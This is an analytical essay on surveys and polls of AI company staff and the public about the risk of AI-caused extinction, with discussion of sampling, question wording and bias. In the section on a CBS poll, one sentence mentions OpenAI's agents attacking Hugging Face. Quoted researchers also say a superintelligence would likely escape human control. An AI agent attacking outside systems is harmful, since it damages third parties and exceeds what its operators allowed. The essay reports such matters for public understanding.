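Axios reporters talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies and found them "increasingly spooked". The writer Jasmine Sun has conducted off-the-record interviews in Silicon Valley. Introducing a podcast episode with her, Qureshi wrote that many AI researchers believe mass job losses are coming and that some think there's a chance their technology will kill everyone. This isn't a careful count, but Sun apparently found more researchers who expect mass job losses than who think extinction is possible.

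Employees were voicing such fears privately well before 2026. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published excerpts from what people at several laboratories had told its staff in confidence. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told TIME that the project had become a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe on their present course. He was describing only the researchers who came to him, who may not be typical of employees at those laboratories.

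### What the critics disputed

Most of the prominent critics disputed the belief without addressing how many employees hold it. Marcus thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, but credits him with showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that nobody has shown AI can improve itself without human help, and that predictions of our imminent death are irresponsible. The Pentagon also rejected the warning, according to the headline of The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. These criticisms of the warning could all be correct even if Coxon is right about what his colleagues believe.

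Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares AI company employees' probabilities of extinction to late-night talk in a student dormitory. On this view, the employees belong to a small community with a habit of putting numbers on things that nobody can estimate. If that's right, an employee who says "more than 10 per cent" may be expressing a mood, or membership of a group, more than a considered forecast. The article also makes the fair point that most of the worried insiders know little about the fields in which they imagine the disaster beginning. Someone who understands how to train a language model may know nothing about viruses or power grids.

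Politicians quickly began citing the testimony as evidence of the danger itself, rather than of what employees believe. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, wrote that the people who build the technology "admit" it could endanger humanity's future, as Common Dreams reported. "Admit" implies that they know this. But nobody has seen AI cause human extinction, so their estimates rest on arguments and on their experience with current models. That experience has some value because they work with systems the public hasn't seen, but it is better evidence of how fast those systems are improving than of whether humanity would survive the result.

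### Palisade Research's interviews

After Coxon's resignation, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the abilities and motivations of AI systems, began publishing video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 of them when SMARTmania described the series.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin flip. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10 per cent or more and called that figure "ridiculously high". Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

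Palisade's staff say in their Q&A that the sample is not representative. They approached people through their own contacts, those who agreed mainly had something to say, and safety teams are over-represented. They also say they broadly agree with Coxon. The only person from Anthropic in the published interviews is a former employee, Jeffrey Ladish, so the series provides almost no evidence of opinion at Anthropic, where the argument began.

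The interviews are more useful for understanding why people who believe this stay. Critics often argue that anyone who truly thought their work might kill everyone would resign, so those who stay can't mean it. Nanda answers that he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduces the risk. In a thread written in a personal capacity, Marks said that developers carry on because of both commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. Someone could give these answers and be sincere, but they fit safety staff best. Someone in Coxon's old job, who makes the models more capable, can use only the argument about rivals, and Coxon told Axios that he sometimes saw "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China behind that argument.

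### "Pacing the Frontier"

The petition that staff of AI companies published in July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, is the nearest thing to a count of worried employees. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signers write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say that industry, governments and society may therefore need the option of buying time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

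The signers want somebody to create a way to slow AI development, but they leave open when to use it. Press reports often wrongly described the text as a request to slow down. It doesn't mention extinction or anybody dying, whereas the 2023 statement on extinction risk named the worst outcome but contained no specific request.

Some signers added comments, which gave varied reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI was clearly talking about survival when he wrote that we must coordinate to slow the race "to survive". Two other comments were not clearly about survival. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI is to be as transformational as electricity, we had better be intentional about introducing it, and Dawn Song of Meta pointed to AI agents that can find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

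The website describes the list as having "over 1000" signers. A copy that a GitHub user saved on 28 July has 1,134 names and anonymous entries (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The website soon showed 1,171, and by September Scripps News reported nearly 1,400. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

We need each company's headcount to turn these counts into percentages of staff. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, and Meta reported about 74,000. Anthropic and OpenAI have been hiring fast, so the table uses a wide range of headcounts for each.

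| Company | Signers on 28 July | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 2,500 to 5,000 (assumed) | 11 to 21% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,000 to 8,000 (assumed) | 4 to 8% |
| Google | 191 | about 183,000 (all of Alphabet) | 0.1% |
| Meta | 62 | about 74,000 | 0.1% |

The figures for Google and Meta are nearly meaningless, because most people there sell advertising, run data centres or work on products that have little to do with advanced AI. If Google had 6,000 people working on its most advanced models, and all the signers were among them, about 3 per cent of that group would have signed. Anthropic's figure needs a smaller correction of the same kind. If half its staff were technical and nearly all the signers came from that half, between a fifth and two-fifths of its technical staff had signed by 28 July.

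So it is fair to say that many people at Anthropic wanted the option of slowing down, but the signatures don't show how many think AI could kill everyone. Some signers, like Weidinger, may have had other reasons. Some people who fear extinction may not have signed, because they never saw the petition, wanted a stronger demand or didn't trust the US government to lead. The low shares of signers at the other companies also don't show that a majority there disagrees, since most people don't sign most petitions.

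### Why public and private views may differ

Coxon says his colleagues are more frightened in private than in public. The most common accusation against him and the others is that they exaggerate their fear in public. Axios summarises the accusation as a claim that Anthropic and OpenAI are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the established companies.

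Pay could bias what employees say about the danger in either direction. An employee with shares has a reason to play the danger down if alarm brings strict laws, and to play it up if alarm makes the technology look valuable. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any of them vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Thomas has only said that he would give up his equity, and Zeteo's writers wondered whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic sold shares to the public. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes Mary Phuong telling Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of what she says because Google DeepMind pays her.

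Employees of AI companies seem to express fear of AI even when no customers or investors are listening, which we wouldn't expect if the fear were mainly marketing. According to Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report, one Anthropic employee wrote in an internal chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", and another replied that this was a good thing. The employees who confided in Gladstone in 2024 did so anonymously, so they had nothing to sell. The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain why the heads of most of the largest technology companies, who have just as much AI to sell, have usually played the danger down.

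Loyalty probably makes employees' public statements milder. Hubinger gave his 10 per cent estimate alongside an assurance that Anthropic is trying its best. Wang and Marks noted that they were writing in a personal capacity.

Fear of exposure also matters, and the petition gives a rough measure of it. Of the 1,134 signers on 28 July, 267 (24 per cent) were anonymous, even though the text was mild and several of the most senior people in the industry had signed by name. Far more people would presumably hide a belief that their employer might end the human race.

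Social pressure inside a company can also work the other way. Anthropic has a reputation for caution and attracts people who worry about AI. A new engineer there who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million may find it easier to keep quiet than to seem careless about everyone's survival. If many people do this, worry about extinction will look more common than it is, even to the employees.

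### How well insiders judge what is common

Turner's "many researchers" and Wang's "common sentiment" are estimates of other people's opinions. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues tested how good researchers are at such estimates in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. This is the survey in which 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. For many questions, respondents gave their own view and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree.

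Some of the guesses were badly wrong. Only 17 per cent of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average they guessed that 47 per cent would agree. They also underestimated how many of their colleagues thought that linguistic structure and ideas from other disciplines were important. Researchers had argued about these questions openly for years, in papers and at conferences, so they had far more chance to learn each other's views than Anthropic employees have to learn each other's private fears.

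Employees may misjudge how common a belief is among their colleagues, and one likely cause is that they hear opinions in proportion to how often others voice them. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff, and 200 of them think there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone. Each of the 200 mentions it once a week. The other 800 think the idea is far-fetched, and each says so once every ten weeks. In an average week, staff make 200 worried remarks and 80 dismissive ones. About 71 per cent of the remarks are worried, although only 20 per cent of the staff are. An honest employee could easily call the fear a common sentiment.

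If worried people mostly keep quiet, as Coxon says executives do in public, everyone may instead underestimate how common the worry is. The NLP survey also covered a scattered field before ChatGPT, and people who share an office may judge each other's views more accurately. But Rob Bensinger's prediction about safety researchers failed even though he knew their field well, which is a reason not to rely on that accuracy.

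### The survey that would settle Coxon's claim

A survey could settle the matter, because these companies, unlike the field of AI research, have complete lists of their members. An independent organisation could draw a random sample of technical staff from each company's payroll and pay them to answer. It would ask for the probability that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2030 and, separately, by 2100. It would also record each person's team, seniority and time at the company, to test Marks's claim about senior staff. A last question, copied from Michael and colleagues, would ask what share of coworkers would answer 5 per cent or more, to check whether people like Turner and Wang judge opinion at their workplaces correctly.

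The organisers should decide in advance what counts as "many" and "normal". Suppose that 70 per cent of staff put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.1 per cent or more, 30 per cent put it at 5 per cent or more, and 8 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Coxon's supporters would correctly say that most of the people building AI think it could kill us all within five years, and his critics would correctly say that most of them think this is very unlikely.

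A high response rate would help more here than a large sample. If the organisers invite 400 people, 280 answer and half of those say yes to a question, the share of all 400 who would say yes must lie between 35 and 65 per cent, whatever the other 120 think. If half the respondents said yes at the response rates that AI Impacts gets, almost any true share would be possible.

Employees might still not trust a promise of anonymity. In an old survey method that addresses this, each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell from a single "yes" what that person believes, but the organisers can still estimate how many people hold the belief. If 60 per cent say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 per cent of the staff hold the belief. This method is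 less precise than a direct question. With 280 answers, the margin of error around that 20 per cent would be about 11 points instead of about 5.

The closest existing project is an anonymous survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, of employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI recruits through channels that let it check that respondents really work there, and plans to publish a report. It says the survey is meant to help it understand how employees raise concerns and how the companies manage risk. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, on The Cognitive Revolution, also focuses on the barriers that potential whistleblowers face. The respondents aren't a random sample, and AIWI has said it won't compare companies, so the results couldn't show whether fear of extinction is normal at Anthropic and unusual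 at Meta. But AIWI has already found a way to reach staff and verify them without their employers' help, which any independent survey would need to do if the companies refused to hand over lists of employees.

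## Opinion polls of the public

Nobody has a complete list of AI researchers, and AI companies don't hand out lists of their staff. But pollsters who study the public have censuses and election results, which show how many young people, graduates or Republicans a country has. If too few young men answer, the pollster can give more weight to those who did. So if people argued about surveys on AI risk only because the surveys asked the wrong people, polls of the public should avoid these arguments.

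In polls since 2023, the share of Americans who appear to believe that AI threatens humanity's survival has ranged from 4 to 73 per cent, depending mostly on the question asked.

### How pollsters make a sample resemble a country

In August 2025 YouGov (2025) polled 1,128 American citizens from its opt-in panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It weighted their answers by gender, age, race, education, region, party and past votes. According to its published tables, the most heavily weighted respondent counted for nearly 100 times as much as the least.

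Weighting corrects only for the differences a pollster knows about. If panel members are more at ease with technology than other people of the same age, education and politics, the results will still be skewed. The margin of error, 3.8 points in this case, covers only random sampling error, not how answers would have changed if YouGov had asked a slightly different question.

### Questions that name the danger

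YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News between 23 and 27 October 2025. According to the blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026), 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it would probably become too advanced for humans to control.

YouGov's tables show that the question about destroying humanity came after at least 50 others. Respondents had already said whether AI content had ever fooled them, whether chatbots made them smarter or dumber, and whether they could ever have a romantic relationship with one. Those questions may have inclined some people to think badly of AI, but such cues don't always change answers much. In the same questionnaire, YouGov asked about the demolition of the White House's East Wing and showed half the respondents a quotation from President Trump praising the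 project. Disapproval was 57 per cent without the quotation and 59 per cent with it.

Between 13 and 15 September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the British research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 adults for Politico in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax (2026). Between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk was very low or non-existent.

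TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the American answers. About 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. These add up to 63 per cent, but many of those who saw a moderate risk probably expect humanity to survive. Futurism, a technology news site, nevertheless ran the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Public First had asked people how large the risk was, and a person can call a risk moderate without being terrified of it.

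CBS News polled about 2,000 Americans in the same week. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though they want to slow the technology down rather than stop it. Harming people is much less extreme than destroying humanity, and someone who had read about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face could reasonably worry about harm without considering extinction.

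Two later polls asked directly about survival. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In October, an ABC News and *Washington Post* poll using an Ipsos panel asked people to rate several risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73 per cent for the hacking of secure computers and 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs. Like the AI researchers, the public puts everyday harms ahead of extinction when asked to rate both.

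### Questions that leave the answer blank

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked Americans and Dutch people to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7 per cent of the Americans and 11 per cent of the Dutch mentioned AI.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, repeated the exercise in Britain with a larger sample. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024 it asked about 1,500 adults to name the three things they thought most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, and kept 1,452 respondents after checking the quality of the answers. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and staff checked the categories by hand.

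| Cause of extinction | Named by British adults |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

A newspaper could use the Yahoo poll to report that most people expect AI to destroy humanity, and this one to report that nine in ten don't think of it. The polls come from different countries and years, but the same gap appears between polls of Americans.

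### One woman, several answers

The same opinion about AI risk can put a person in the majority in some polls and the minority in others, depending on the question. An American who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, would say no if asked whether this is likely. If asked how large the risk is, she may well say "moderate", since a 1 in 20 chance of everybody dying is bad by any ordinary standard. She would also say that she is concerned. But if asked to list three likely causes of extinction, she might write nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic.

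The table lists eight polls of Americans, with the questions paraphrased. Two of them come up again below: Rethink Priorities (2023), a survey of 2,444 adults, and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters.

| Question | Pollster or sponsor | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one of these causes of extinction is most likely? | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 4% chose AI |
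| What three things are most likely to cause extinction? (own words) | Existential Risk Observatory | before August 2024 | 7% named AI |
| Which of these are most likely to cause extinction? (up to three) | YouGov | August 2025 | 16% chose AI |
| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | The Argument | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| How high is the risk of extinction from AI? | ABC News and *The Washington Post* | October 2026 | 33% said high |
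| How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | 53% said somewhat or very |
| How large is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Public First for Politico | September 2026 | 63% said moderate or more |
| How concerned are you about a threat to human survival? | Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | 73% |

The polls' dates don't explain the order of their results. The Argument asked its question seven months after Yahoo, and after more alarming news, but got a share about half as large. Part of the difference may come from the samples, since one covered registered voters and the other all adults. Some people may also take "destroy humanity" to include ruin or subjugation, which "go extinct" doesn't suggest.

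Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. In 2023 YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause extinction at any time, and 44 per cent said somewhat or very likely. When Rethink Priorities asked that April about the next 50 years, 22 per cent said at least moderately likely, and 9 per cent said so for the next ten years. Rethink Priorities also offered the answer "slightly likely", which probably drew some people who would otherwise have picked "somewhat".

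### What each kind of question measures

An open question misses people who take AI seriously but think of other dangers first. A prompted question names a danger and asks people to judge it, and some will form an opinion on the spot. Rethink Priorities calls such answers "pseudo-opinions", and in 2023 it was doing further research on how people think about AI risk.

British polls give some idea of the size of the gap between prompted and unprompted answers. In 2023, 17 per cent of British adults chose AI from YouGov's list of possible causes of extinction, nearly twice the 9 per cent who named it unprompted a year later. Most other risks did worse on the list than unprompted. Climate change got 38 per cent from the list and 58 per cent unprompted, probably because people who wrote their own answers nearly always gave three, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. AI did better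 on the list even though people chose fewer items.

Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible when they see it, or they may think of it but be afraid of looking silly. In the second case, the open question understates how many people believe in the danger. The 2023 American survey roughly tested this by asking people to guess how many others thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 per cent and the average 18, but only 9 per cent said so themselves. Some respondents may have been hiding their own view, but people may also overestimate how worried others are, as researchers misjudged their peers in the survey by Julian Michael and his colleagues.

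People who believe AI could destroy humanity differ in how strongly they believe it and how often they think about it. A pollster has to decide how strong the belief must be, and how readily it must come to mind, before it counts, so neither figure is the one true share. The better question depends on the use. Someone planning an information campaign needs the open question, because it shows how many people already have AI in mind. A politician who wants to know how voters will react once her opponent raises the subject would learn more from the prompted one.

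### Did September change minds?

Many readers took the September polls as a response to Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed. SmarterArticles concludes that belief in the danger "rose on cue", from 53 per cent in Yahoo's October 2025 poll to 63 per cent in Politico's. But the wording of the questions could explain the entire difference, because Yahoo asked whether destruction was likely and Politico asked whether there was at least a moderate risk, which is easier to agree with.

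Large shares of Americans agreed with such statements years earlier. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported a May 2023 poll in which 61 per cent believed AI could threaten civilisation. YouGov also asked 20,810 adults that year how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. About 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people.

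To detect a change in opinion, a pollster has to repeat a question word for word. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 36 per cent said it was in August, and 39 per cent in the poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. With samples of that size, chance alone would produce a three-point gap roughly one time in ten. In Pew's longer series, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent by the middle of 2026, before Coxon resigned. The public has grown warier, but mostly over years, and neither question is about extinction.

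In the Reuters poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the companies' September calls for a slowdown. Politico asked people in six countries whether staff at AI laboratories sincerely believe that AI "will kill us all" or are marketing their products. In every country, more people thought them sincere, according to a Romanian report, *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima 2026). Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to suspect marketing.

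### Pew's experts and Pew's public

Pew Research Center polled the public in August 2024, with a response rate of either 91 or 3 per cent depending on how it is calculated. That autumn it put many of the same questions to 1,013 AI experts, and in 2025 it published a comparison of the answers. To find experts, Pew's staff collected the names of people who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them in 2023 and 2024, and invited those who lived in the United States.

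| Question | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 11% | 47% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 58% | 56% |

The experts were far more optimistic about AI than the public, but a majority of them shared the public's fear that regulation will be too weak. None of these questions is about extinction, and people who are optimistic about AI in general can still fear it.

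Few people spend years on a technology that they expect to do harm, so a list of conference presenters favours optimists. It leaves out engineers whose employers don't let them publish, and teachers, lawyers and nurses who know a great deal about what AI does at work. The choice of conferences also affects the result. Pew found that 63 per cent of the men among its experts expected a positive effect, but only 36 per cent of the women. The figure for all experts was 56 per cent, so about three-quarters of them must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50 per cent. A pollster who picked more conferences on ethics or policy, where women are probably better represented, would have found less enthusiastic experts.

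Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, would say that experts are calmer because they know AI better. He called the Politico results a typical "techno-panic" and noted that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. In his view, people fear AI before they have much experience of it. That could explain part of the gap Pew found. But when YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that a technology would end the human race, 43 per cent of those who had ever worked in the technology industry said yes, compared with 41 per cent of everybody. Working in the industry didn't reassure people about that danger, though the question was not specifically about AI.

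### The audience at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They could answer a few questions on their phones before and after the talk. The 89 people who answered both times put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average before the talk and 56.9 per cent after it. Soares and a co-author wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reports the results.

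The respondents were clearly self-selected, because they had chosen to attend. Some 129 people, or 72 per cent of the audience, answered the first questionnaire, a higher response rate than AI Impacts gets in its surveys. Almost half of the 89 said they had heard or read a great deal about the subject or were experts on it.

The paper allows a comparison with other polls, because the organisers also asked whether people agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience agreed. In a national YouGov poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023, 70 per cent did, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 per cent did. The audience and undergraduate figures could be used to support opposite claims about whether Harvard fears AI, but only 4 of the 89 people in the audience were undergraduates.

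The audience's answers also provide a little evidence on whether the arguments persuade people who are new to them. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates after the talk and none lowered theirs. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Severin Field's short texts had hardly changed anyone's views, so an hour-long talk may persuade people more than five minutes of reading. But the newcomers were interested enough to spend an evening on the subject, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to the author.

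### Polls that somebody paid for

In September 2026 Data for Progress, a polling firm, surveyed over 1,300 likely voters on a bill by Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, with majorities among Democrats, independents and Republicans. The article doesn't include the question's wording or the poll's funder.

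Campaigners often commission polls because a large majority helps their cause, and they don't have to publish unfavorable results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. Companies commission polls too. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google. By contrast, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, describe Pew as nonpartisan and say it takes no policy positions.

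A sponsor can influence a poll's result through the wording of the question alone. In April 2023 YouGov found that between 58 and 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause on some AI research, and between 19 and 23 per cent opposed one. One version of its question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter asking for the pause. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" leaders had signed, added that others disagreed, and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. The more neutral wording lowered support by up to ten points, but there were still about twice as many supporters as opponents.

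The Politico poll is a similar check on the Data for Progress poll. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing because AI is already good enough and continuing because of the benefits. The pause was chosen by 48 per cent of Americans, 20 points less than support for the bill, and 31 per cent chose to continue. However, 22 per cent of Politico's respondents didn't know, against at most 7 per cent in the other poll. Among people who took a side, 61 per cent chose the pause in Politico's poll and 73 per cent supported the bill in the Data for Progress poll. Most Americans with an opinion favoured a pause in both polls, but a campaigner who says that two-thirds of voters want this bill is relying on the more favourable question.

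In the same month, 55 per cent of respondents told Reuters and Ipsos that slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13 per cent said it would be bad. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The public seems to lean towards caution regardless of who funds the poll. It is harder to say how strongly, or whether people would still favour caution after hearing the downsides of a pause.

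### Agreement and belief

A voter can tell a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity and then never think of it again. If the belief guides her conduct, it should affect her vote, her donations or her choice of work.

Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction seems to have almost no influence on what people say they vote on. The best evidence comes from a poll by The Argument, an American political magazine, which also asked voters to name their two most important issues. Only 6 per cent included AI. Of all voters, 27 per cent thought extinction likely, and 25 per cent thought it likely but did not name AI. So only about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly more than among voters in general.

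The magazine's headline said that these voters "don't care", which is too harsh. With only two choices, a person who can't pay her rent may leave out something she cares about a lot. But other evidence also suggests that public concern is low. In 2023, 72 per cent of Americans told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. SmarterArticles reports that a February 2026 protest in London, which its organisers called the largest ever about AI safety, drew about 300 people.

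The same article is less convincing when it infers from Gallup's survey of Americans' worries that people don't volunteer AI as a concern. Gallup chose the survey's 16 topics and did not include AI, so respondents had no chance to mention it. When Public First included AI development in a list for more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked it among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026). Many of them may have been thinking of jobs.

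Inaction doesn't prove that people are insincere. When YouGov asked Americans to choose likely causes of extinction from a list, more than half chose nuclear war, yet few of them march against it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. People who feel that way have little reason to act, even if they are certain of disaster.

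People who agree about the danger can also want different policies. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of Trump voters and 17 per cent of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58 per cent of Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44 per cent of Trump voters. About 61 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, so at least 17 per cent of Trump voters saw such a risk but didn't choose the pause. Nearly half of Trump voters said that the United States shouldn't let other countries overtake it in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

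A pollster could get closer to the beliefs that guide votes by showing voters pairs of invented candidates who differ on AI, taxes and health care, and measuring how often a candidate's position on AI outweighs the rest. Even then, the results would describe only voters' current priorities. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans in elections, which became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it.
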